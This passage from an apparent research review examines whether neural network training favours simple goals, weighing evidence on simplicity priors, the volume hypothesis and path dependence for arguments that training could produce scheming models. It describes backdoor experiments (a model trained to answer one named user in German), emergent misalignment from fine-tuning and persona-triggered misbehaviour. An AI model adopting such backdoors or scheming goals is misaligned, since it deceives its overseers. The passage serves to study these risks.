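L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists using the task and the name. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up far more of the input than a name does and so needs a smaller coefficient. The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

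| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | L from the formula | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72.0% |

Only the general pattern is worth comparing, because the two right-hand columns measure different things and Clarke and colleagues devised the formula to explain the effect.

A simplicity account predicts this pattern if "simple" means "needs small changes to the weights". In CoinRun, the extra levels ruled out the easiest rule and left the next easiest, which was the intended one. The same logic applies here, except that the next easiest rule is the backdoor. Defining simplicity as program length doesn't predict the pattern, because code that checks for the name Michael probably isn't longer than code that recognizes a request to continue a list.

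Even the version based on small weights fails to predict some of the results. According to the formula, poisoned examples alone can't create the backdoor, however many there are, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned it from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, the model never answered Michael in German, and a prior over functions that ignores the optimizer can't explain that difference.

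### Short descriptions or features already learned

Pretraining a model on different data may greatly change how easily it can build a rule from features it already has, but it doesn't change the rule's description length in a fixed language. Experiments that vary the pretraining can therefore separate explanations based on description length from those based on the model's existing features.

Warstadt (2023) reported an early result of this kind in a seminar talk. Language models learned from examples that fitted both a rule about linguistic structure and a rule about surface features of the text. The more text a model had seen in pretraining, the more it generalized according to the linguistic rule. The rules were the same throughout, so a fixed measure of their length cannot explain the change.

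*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a similar effect for misalignment, using small models and artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, then aligned the models and fine-tuned them to misbehave on one task. On the hardest task, a larger misaligned share in pretraining made the misbehaviour spread more to other tasks. The ratio of its strength on other tasks to its strength on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37.

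In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the researchers prepared a model just before fine-tuning by training it to respond to an unusual prompt, such as one that casts it as a competitor, the way it normally responds to its default prompt. They then fine-tuned it on a bad behaviour under the unusual prompt. The preparation made the behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions they tried. For cheating under the competitor prompt, their measure of how confined the behaviour was to its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

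Li and colleagues changed the form of the fine-tuning data but kept its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returns the same advice. Switching formats reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. A rule such as "be harmful everywhere" is equally short in both formats, so its length doesn't explain the drop.

Li and colleagues also predicted which questions would bring out the misalignment, using only the original model. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the model's activations were from their average on the fine-tuning data. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. This figure probably overstates the accuracy for individual questions, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 and reported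 the best-performing layer. But a model that had adopted the rule "be harmful everywhere" would not show such a strong pattern.

The best evidence for description length comes from networks trained from scratch, which have no pretrained features to reuse. This evidence includes Paren's bit strings, Scimeca and colleagues' cues, and Marty and colleagues' switch points. Evidence from pretrained language models mostly supports reuse. Clarke and colleagues' results fit either explanation, because their account depends on both which rules the data excludes and how prominent each feature already is in the network.

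Measuring description length relative to what the model already knows, as Ebtekar and colleagues proposed, can combine the two explanations. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex features. By such a measure, a schemer's goal could be simpler than an aligned goal for one model but more complex for another with different pretraining.

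## Whether untrained networks favour simple functions

The idealization's first claim is that a network's prior over functions tracks description length. Researchers can test this without any training by drawing many sets of weights at random and checking which functions the resulting networks compute.

### Counting functions from random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a small network up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a single output of 0 or 1, which made it small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 outputs describes a function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3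 × 10^38) such functions.

A few functions kept recurring in the ten billion draws, whereas if every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up in about 1% of draws and the thousandth in about 0.001%. If this pattern holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only the first ten or so. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

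The researchers then compared these frequencies with the functions' complexity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, can't be computed in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run for a very long time, others never stop, and no general method can tell which are which. The researchers therefore used Lempel-Ziv compression. They wrote out each function's 128 answers in the numerical order of the inputs and counted the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string.

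All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean formula for a function and with two measures of how easily changing the input changes the output. The result therefore doesn't depend on one compression method, but a cryptographic hash would not count as simple by any of these measures.

### An upper bound without a lower one

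The theoretical explanation adapts a theorem of Levin's. If a universal machine runs random programs, the probability of an output x is at least 2^(-K(x)) and at most a constant multiple of that. For simpler systems, including networks with random weights, there is a weaker result:

P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on f.

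Suppose a function fills 1/1,024 of weight space. If every function is given a code, with shorter codes for functions that fill more of the space, this one needs about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the architecture can reconstruct the codes, so those 10 bits and a description of the architecture specify the function. A function that fills a large share of weight space therefore can't be complex, provided that the architecture has a short description. The argument assumes a finite number of weight settings, which is true of weights that a computer stores with limited precision.

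A simple function can still be unlikely, because it may have a short description that the network has no good way to use. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) give an example from biology, where random genetic sequences fold into RNA shapes. Two symmetric shapes had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as likely as the other, which needs isolated bonds that rarely form. Mingard, Rees and colleagues report a similar case for networks with five inputs. The function that checks whether the last two bits are equal has a simple output string, 1001 repeated eight times, but it never came up in 100 million draws.

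Dingle and colleagues also showed that functions far less likely than the bound allows are rarely drawn, even taken together. Ignoring constants, those at least 20 bits less likely account for at most about one draw in 500,000. Most draws therefore produce functions whose probability is close to the bound, but any particular simple function may still be extremely unlikely.

The missing lower bound is a problem for alignment arguments. Concluding that training favours a schemer because its goal is simpler requires knowing that simple functions have large volumes, and the upper bound establishes only that complex functions have small ones.

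Critics add that we learn little about neural networks in particular from the bound, since it would hold even for a system that could compute only constant or linear functions. In Dingle and colleagues' own tests, a perceptron, a network with a single neuron, obeyed the bound even though no perceptron can compute whether two bits differ. Obeying the bound is therefore no evidence that a system resembles Solomonoff induction, which can learn any computable pattern. A limited system can also appear to favour simple functions because it can't express complex ones. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) reports that the bias in quantum networks shrank when the networks could express every function.

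Valle Pérez and colleagues partly avoided this objection by checking that their network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions. They also acknowledged that the theory doesn't prove that a system is biased, only that any bias will follow the bound. The evidence for a strong bias in neural networks therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

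If a network favours simple functions and also generalizes well, something else about it might explain the good generalization. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in its final form in 2025, addresses this by changing the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture the same. The networks had seven inputs, up to ten layers, and an S-shaped activation function called tanh. (An activation function is the non-linear step that each neuron applies to its input.)

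Such networks have two regimes, depending on the variance of their initial weights. When the variance is small, the network is in the ordered regime, and the activations for different inputs become more similar with each layer. In the chaotic regime, small differences between inputs grow until the outputs for similar inputs are unrelated. Mingard and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the weights, scaled to the network's width, from 1, near the border between the regimes, to 8, well into the chaotic one. They showed that in an infinitely wide and deep network, all functions become equally likely as the weights grow.

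At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Even that bias isn't enough to make a random draw likely to be simple, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability is proportional to 2^(-αK), where K is its complexity in bits, then at α = 1 the falling probability exactly cancels the growing number of functions, and a random draw is as likely to have a complexity of 120 bits as 20. At α = 0.8, a complexity of 120 bits is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as 20. Networks at a standard deviation of 1 were close to the α = 1 case, and those at 8 resembled the α = 0.8 case.

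The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance. On simple targets, the networks that started with small weights made far fewer errors than the chaotic ones. They most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks typically learned more complex functions. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

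Mingard and colleagues could also predict these results from two measurements. The first was the share of random draws at each level of complexity. The second was the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Multiplying the two gave a predicted distribution of complexity, which captured the main trends in trained networks for three targets, several sizes of training set and both weight settings. The prediction concerns how complex the learned function will be, not which function of that complexity the network will learn. (Whether training picks individual functions in proportion to their prior probability is a separate question.)

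On two standard image datasets, larger initial weights and more layers also led to worse generalization. The researchers could not repeat the full prediction for those networks because they were too large.

The experiment supports the view that the prior matters, but it is evidence against equating that prior with Kolmogorov complexity. The networks with small and large weights had the same architecture and could express the same functions, and each function had the same complexity in both. They differed only in the distribution of their initial weights, which changed which functions were likely.

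### Short formulas and weight decay

Mingard's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, uses a complexity measure that, unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, is directly connected to a network's structure. Any Boolean function can be written as a list of alternatives, such as "A and not B, or C". Its complexity is the number of times variables appear in the shortest such formula, which is three in this example. Mingard built two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are all -1, 0 or 1, so that each hidden neuron represents one alternative. The length of the shortest formula then equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights such a network needs to compute the function. This result is similar to the link between weight norm and description length that Musat proved for looped networks, but it is exact and more limited in scope.

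With four inputs, 100 million random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were generally more common, but formula length predicted frequency far from perfectly. Mingard also derived how the probabilities shrink as the number of inputs grows, and the results show how much the missing lower bound can matter. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for a network with 20 inputs and 2^19 hidden neurons.

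| Function | Length of shortest formula | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a different answer on just one of the 2^20 inputs | 20 | 2^(-230) |
| Checks whether two particular bits differ | 4 | 2^(-1,100,000) |

The second function is much simpler but vastly less likely. Each hidden neuron contributes a random alternative, and all of them must be compatible with the function. Almost any alternative is compatible with the first function, but only two in nine with the second. These figures are specific to an unusual and extremely wide design, but they show that a simplicity ranking can get relative probabilities badly wrong even when the simplicity measure was designed for the network.

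Mingard next sampled from the weight settings that fit a training set, with and without weight decay. Weight decay strengthened the existing bias by multiplying a function's probability by roughly e^(-λL), where L is the length of the function's shortest formula and λ is the strength of the decay. When the target was parity on four of seven bits, which needs a formula of length 32, the network with weight decay learned exactly that formula. Parity on all seven bits needs a formula of length 448, and on that target the networks never did better than chance and got worse with more data. A program for seven-bit parity is hardly longer than one for four-bit parity, so these networks penalized the length of a particular kind of formula rather than the length of programs in general.

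### How architecture changes the bias

Early studies mostly used ReLU, an activation function that passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For very wide ReLU networks, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proved that adding layers strengthens the preference for functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer. Adding layers had the opposite effect in the chaotic tanh networks, so greater depth does not always favour simplicity.

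In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many network designs. They gave the networks random weights, computed the output at each point of a grid, and measured the output's complexity by frequency, by a similar method based on polynomials, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

| Feature of the network | Effect on functions computed with random weights |
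|---|---|
| ReLU | almost always simple, at any depth or weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation function | more complex, especially with many layers or large weights |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer | weight size stops mattering |
| Residual connections | simple at any depth, with every activation function tested |
| Multiplying activations together, as attention layers do | more complex |
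| More neurons per layer | no effect |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, by adding up sine waves with random strengths. Gradient descent could train it, but it did not generalize. They concluded that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. Researchers may have settled on components such as ReLU partly because they happen to suit real-world data.

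The choice of activation function also affected trained networks. On a modular arithmetic task, ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples when the correct function had a high frequency. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded after the researchers tuned the scale of their activations. In another experiment, both a digit and a band of colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, and a moderate increase in scale made them rely more on the digit. The preference for colour over shape in earlier shortcut experiments may therefore depend on the architecture as well as on the two rules.

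### Tests on transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine some components that favour simple functions with others that favour complex ones. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared random transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. They measured sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random bit of the input changes the answer, which is about 1/2 for a typical Boolean function. With weights drawn uniformly from a wide range, transformers had much lower sensitivity than LSTMs. With the small initial weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the gap was smaller.

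Teney and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly compressible, but replacing the activation function with tanh or a sine wave made them more complex. This suggests that the bias towards simplicity comes from the same components in transformers as in simpler networks.

More recent studies mostly test trained transformers, so they measure the combined effect of architecture and training. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped bits in the training inputs but kept the original labels. Transformers could still learn some regular functions, such as the majority vote of 5 bits out of 40. When the target was a random function of a few bits, the transformers usually learned the wrong function while reaching nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data. Peters and colleagues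 attribute this partly to simplicity bias and partly to the noise, because the best function for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true one. LSTMs, which have a weaker simplicity bias, also failed.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the main non-linear functions in a transformer with curves tuned to a particular task, then trained new networks from scratch. On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the tuned networks learned two to three times as fast. Most of the gains didn't carry over to other algorithmic tasks, and many tuned designs did worse on those tasks than a standard transformer. On ordinary text, tuning brought only small gains, which transferred well between data sets. Standard transformers thus seem to suit language better than arithmetic. If their bias depended only on program length, addition should be among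 the easiest tasks for them to learn, because the program for it is short.

### From truth tables to goals and honesty

Common architectures strongly disfavour irregular functions, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to large models. It supports Hubinger's reply to the parody about overfitting, since a function that gives wrong answers on an arbitrary half of all inputs is highly irregular. But a schemer and an aligned model both follow regular rules, as do a direct translator and a human simulator. Choosing between them requires knowing each rule's volume, and functions of similar complexity can have very different volumes. An estimated difference of 50 bits between two goals is small compared with the possible errors in a simplicity ranking.

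The bias towards low sensitivity also doesn't settle whether training produces schemers, although Belrose and Pope expected a preference for smooth functions to count against them. Rare exceptions barely change a function's average sensitivity, as with the lookup table of stored images. So a model that misbehaved only on a rare, unmistakable signal could have almost the same average sensitivity as one that never misbehaved.

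Researchers also can't repeat the original experiment on a large model. No feasible number of random draws would produce a network that can hold a conversation, let alone one that has goals, and nobody can list a language model's answers to every possible input to compress them. Any estimate would have to extrapolate from functions common enough to observe to far rarer ones. A model's weights are also no longer a random draw by the time it could acquire a goal like a schemer's. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to those present at initialization.

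## Whether gradient descent samples from that prior

The idealization's second claim is that gradient descent behaves like conditioning the prior on the training data. If so, developers could in principle replace gradient descent with guess-and-check, drawing weights at random until a draw fits the training data. This is far too slow to use in practice, because a function that answers at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 examples with two possible labels, and each further example halves that chance. But researchers can run guess-and-check on tiny problems, estimate its results on larger ones, and compare the networks it finds with ones trained by gradient descent.

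Most of these comparisons test the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks generalize whatever the optimizer, because solutions that generalize well fill most of the volume of parameter space that fits the data. This is weaker than the second claim, since gradient descent and guess-and-check could both generalize well and still tend to produce different functions. Arguments about schemers or human simulators depend on the second claim, because they compare models that all do well on data like the training set.

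### Sampling within and between basins

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows a partly random path because it uses small samples of the data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would follow the Langevin equation, which describes a particle pushed around by random collisions. At the right noise level, such a process visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its Bayesian posterior probability.

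Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the term "strong volume hypothesis" for the idea that training samples from the posterior. They think it is probably false for real networks. Even an optimizer designed to sample from the posterior would need unrealistically long runs. SGD also doesn't sample networks in proportion to their posterior probability near any particular solution.

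For example, suppose the loss near a solution forms a valley that curves 100 times as strongly across its width as along its length. The posterior is then about 10 times as long as it is wide. Gradient descent shrinks the distance to the bottom exponentially in each direction, at a rate proportional to the curvature in that direction. When a round cloud of starting points has shrunk by 10% along the valley, it has shrunk by a factor of about 38,000 across it (0.9^100 is about 1/38,000). The cloud is then about 34,000 times as long as it is wide.

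Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible. Training might sample incorrectly within a basin, a connected region of low loss, but still end up in each basin with probability proportional to its volume. That would be enough for an alignment argument only if the models it compares are in different basins. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that performance on new data can vary greatly along a path of low training loss. If a schemer and an aligned model were in the same basin, the weaker version wouldn't predict which one training produces.

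### How closely the two methods agree

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provided the best early support for the second claim in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and stopping once it classified all of them correctly. They treated two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows 2^100 (about 10^30) functions. They then drew a million samples from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, based on the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks.

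The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The frequencies of the most common functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, data sets and optimizers, and concluded that the optimizer has only a second-order effect.

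This is good evidence about common functions, but alignment arguments often depend on rare ones. A million draws are too few to estimate probabilities much below one in a million, or about 20 bits. The calculation for a schemer's simpler goal assumes that a function 50 bits less likely under the prior is also 50 bits less likely after training, so the experiment can't test that assumption.

Errors on different test images were also nearly independent, so the agreement may largely mean that both methods had high error rates on the same images. The comparison treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary images, however differently they behave on other inputs, so a schemer and an aligned model could count as the same function.

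#### Guess-and-check on small data sets

Running guess-and-check directly gave less agreement. Chiang and colleagues had reported that it generalizes about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, using each method to generate 2,000 networks that separate 0s from 7s, with 16 training images. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%.

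Those initial weights came from a wide range, which makes a network's outputs large. Once its predicted labels are right, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, and training nearly stops. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check didn't improve, because rescaling a layer's weights in these networks doesn't change the labels they predict.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from weights that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost every case. It tended to find networks with a wider margin, meaning the boundary between the two classes was further from the training images. This bias comes from the optimizer, and conditioning the prior on correct labels would not produce it.

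#### More data

Experiments with more data had favoured the volume hypothesis. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), the zero-error solutions that filled most of the volume had high test accuracy, though the network was small and the spiral data set simple. Yang and colleagues later found that the solutions with the most volume often did at least as well as highly tuned SGD. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggested that the amount of data explains the conflicting results. They tested three architectures on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which each have ten classes.

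They allowed each weight to be only 1 or -1 so that the possible settings could be counted, which still gives 2^75,958 settings for the smallest network. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through these settings that increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid a combination to visit all of them equally often indicates how many settings produce that combination. The table shows test accuracy for the basic architecture. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

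| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Across all three architectures, gradient descent led by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 with 600. For the deeper architecture on MNIST, though, the lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

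Whether the two methods are converging depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points has to shrink as both approach 100% accuracy, but the ratio of their errors does not. With the basic architecture on MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. Between those sizes, the ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. So only the Fashion-MNIST results suggest convergence on both measures, and 600 images is still very little data.

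### Width, depth and the right answer

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that the volume hypothesis can fail completely. The paper studies matrix factorization, in which a simplified network multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Reconstruction is possible if the hidden matrix has low rank. In a rank-one matrix, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row, so a 5 × 5 matrix depends on 9 numbers instead of 25.

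If a very wide network has random weights, the entries of the product of its weight matrices are almost independent. Fitting the measurements then reveals nothing about the rest of the matrix, so guess-and-check does no better than ignoring the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights succeeds in at least one such case, a two-layer network with no activation function.

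Depth has the opposite effect. Each multiplication by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, so a product of many such matrices is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check finds a good approximation approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Alexander and colleagues confirmed both patterns in experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements.

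The theorems are narrow because they use slightly different distributions of weights, and the first doesn't cover ReLU, the most common activation function in the experiments on random networks. But they rule out the general claim that any network with enough weights will generalize without help from the optimizer. They also show that guess-and-check succeeds when the prior favours the right kind of answer, as the deep network's prior favours rank one. An argument that uses volume to predict a model's goal would similarly have to show which goals the architecture favours.

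The failure in wide networks is compatible with the good agreement that Mingard and colleagues found using an infinite-width approximation. A wide network's outputs on two inputs are related if the inputs resemble each other. Handwritten digits resemble each other, whereas the columns of the hidden matrix correspond to inputs with nothing in common.

Experiments on ordinary networks don't support a simple rule about width and depth either. In Peleg and Hein's tests, extra width helped SGD but not guess-and-check, and extra depth tended to hurt both. In Pakman and colleagues' tests, extra width usually helped random networks too, and extra depth had mixed effects.

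### Solutions that fit the data and still fail

The volume hypothesis also has to explain why training avoids bad solutions that researchers know exist. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced "poisoned" solutions by training networks on the normal data while rewarding wrong answers on a second set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, a poisoned network and a normal one both classified every training image correctly, but the poisoned network scored 28.2% on test images, compared with 97.1% for the normal one.

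On a simpler task with two classes arranged in a spiral, Huang and colleagues found poisoned networks that scored below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. They easily found one near every point they checked along the path of normal training, which ended at 98.5%. Bad solutions are therefore close to that path, so something must steer training past them.

They explain this by the volume of the low-loss region around each solution. To estimate it, they moved the weights in random directions from the solution and measured how far they could go before the loss passed a threshold. On the house numbers, the region around a normal solution had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the region around a poisoned one. A small difference in width is enough to produce this ratio. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

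However, a poisoned network has to fit extra examples, which leaves its weights less freedom whether the labels are right or wrong. Fan and colleagues separated the effect of extra examples from the effect of wrong labels by adding correct examples instead. They trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST images, then measured how far the weights could move when the network was required to fit only 60 of those images. The regions of weights that met this requirement were smaller than those around networks trained on the 60 images alone, yet the networks trained on all the images scored about 98% on test images and those trained on 60 scored about 68%.

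A small region is therefore a sign that the weights contain more information, which may be good or bad. Volume can explain a failure to generalize, as when training on 60 images never finds the better digit classifiers. An intended rule could likewise have too little volume for training to find it until more data rules out the alternatives with more volume.

On two other tasks, with larger training sets, Fan and colleagues found that training produced solutions with smaller regions than known alternatives. They suggest that many small regions could add up to a large total. Because this is possible, measuring regions one at a time can't refute the volume hypothesis.

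#### How precise the estimates are

These measurements are also very rough. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually flat directions contribute almost all of a region's volume, and random directions tend to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the simple method usually underestimates volumes by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. They also measured how far the weights can move before the network's outputs change, rather than before its loss rises.

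One estimate puts the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, from its initial distribution of weights at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, allowing for slight differences in behaviour. That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights. Storing each weight at standard precision takes only 32 bits, so the estimate is far above the length of the model's shortest description. It is much too coarse to detect a difference of 50 bits between two possible goals.

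Scherlis and Belrose also confirmed that a poisoned image classifier ended up with a smaller volume than a normal one, though its volume was larger for much of training. They consider their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but not enough to establish any specific version of it. A more direct test would estimate the volume of the starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, since that volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour.

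### Different runs on the same data

Researchers can also look for path dependence by comparing repeated runs on the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, so that it no longer followed, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

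A perfect Bayesian sampler could also produce this spread, because independent draws will differ if the posterior gives similar weight to several rules. The spread therefore does not establish high path dependence, though people often take it as evidence of it. To demonstrate path dependence, an experimenter has to deliberately change the training path and show that the odds of learning each rule change, as Scimeca and colleagues did by starting from networks that already classified by shape.

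Either way, the BERT result is a problem for arguments that predict a single outcome. Even if training favoured schemers on average, it might produce them in only some runs, and normal test scores might not reveal which ones.

### Grokking

Grokking, by contrast, seems to be evidence of low path dependence. It is an improvement on new examples, often sudden, that comes long after a network has fit its training data. Researchers first observed it on small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network appears to memorize the training answers first, then gradually build a general method, and finally drop what it memorized. So what it learns first does not lock it in.

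Fan and colleagues measured the volume around a network's weights during grokking on arithmetic modulo 97. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the training loss but greatly improved test accuracy. The volume shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was still flat. They consider this consistent with the volume hypothesis, because training reaches the large region first. This explains the early memorization, but not why the network later leaves a larger region for a smaller one.

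One possible reason is weight decay, which their optimizer, AdamW, applies by default. Fan and colleagues also cite compression experiments suggesting that a network's complexity falls during grokking. If so, the general method is simpler as an algorithm but has less volume around it, so the two measures rank the two solutions in opposite orders. An alignment argument that infers larger volume from a shorter program would get this case wrong, at least if it relied on the volume around a single solution.

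Grokking also shows that a network can change how it generalizes while its training loss stays almost constant. A bad rule learned early may disappear with more training, but so could a good one. If training favoured schemers for their simplicity and path dependence were low, an aligned model partway through training would be little evidence that the final model would be aligned.

### How long networks remember where they started

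In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from initial weights of different sizes, with the largest 25 times the smallest, and used 10 random seeds for each size. The table shows how much average test accuracy varied with the size of the initial weights for a nine-layer network trained with batches of 128 images.

| Training method | Spread in test accuracy |
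|---|---|
| SGD with a low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 points |
| AdamW, same learning rate | 4.7 points |
| Muon, same learning rate | 4.0 points |
| SGD with standard tuned settings | 0.0 points |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. With a low rate, SGD fit over 99.5% of the training images whatever the size of the starting weights, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% down to 59%. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made almost no difference. The best test accuracy, 94.2%, came from the tuned settings, which combined a learning rate 100 times as high with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images.

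These networks use batch normalization, which, like layer normalization, should make the size of the initial weights nearly irrelevant to which functions untrained networks compute. If the prior over functions is almost the same in every case, it can't explain a 26-point difference. The difference must then come from how training proceeds from each starting point.

#### What makes a network forget

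The weights a network ends with can depend on where training started, even when different final weights fit the data equally well. Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, its output is a × b × input, and the correct product is 1. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a² - b² never changes. A network that starts with a² - b² = 0 ends at a = b = 1 (or both at -1), while one that starts with a² - b² = 4 can end at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Both fit the data perfectly. Weight decay makes the difference a² - b² shrink exponentially, and the noise and finite steps of real SGD also shrink it, though more slowly.

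Das and colleagues use this to estimate how quickly larger networks forget. For each mechanism, they add up a quantity over all training steps, where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay:

- noise in plain SGD: the sum of η²/B;
- weight decay: the sum of λη;
- adaptive optimizers such as Adam: the sum of η.

Forgetting requires a total of roughly one or more. For low-rate SGD, the total is only about 0.01 even after 5,000 passes, because η is squared. At a higher learning rate, weight decay with a total of 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 cut it to less than 1 point. Das and colleagues derived these formulas from much simpler networks and treat them as a guide rather than a theorem.

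Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes low path dependence, meaning that the early stages of training have little effect on the final model. His separate argument about early substitutes for the objective assumes high path dependence. Given these results, which argument applies may depend on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

Even if the initial weights stop affecting the result, training may not sample from the prior of random networks. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from pressures that accumulate during training. If so, an argument could still ignore the path training takes, but its prior would need to include the effects of the optimizer and its settings.

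#### Biases of particular optimizers

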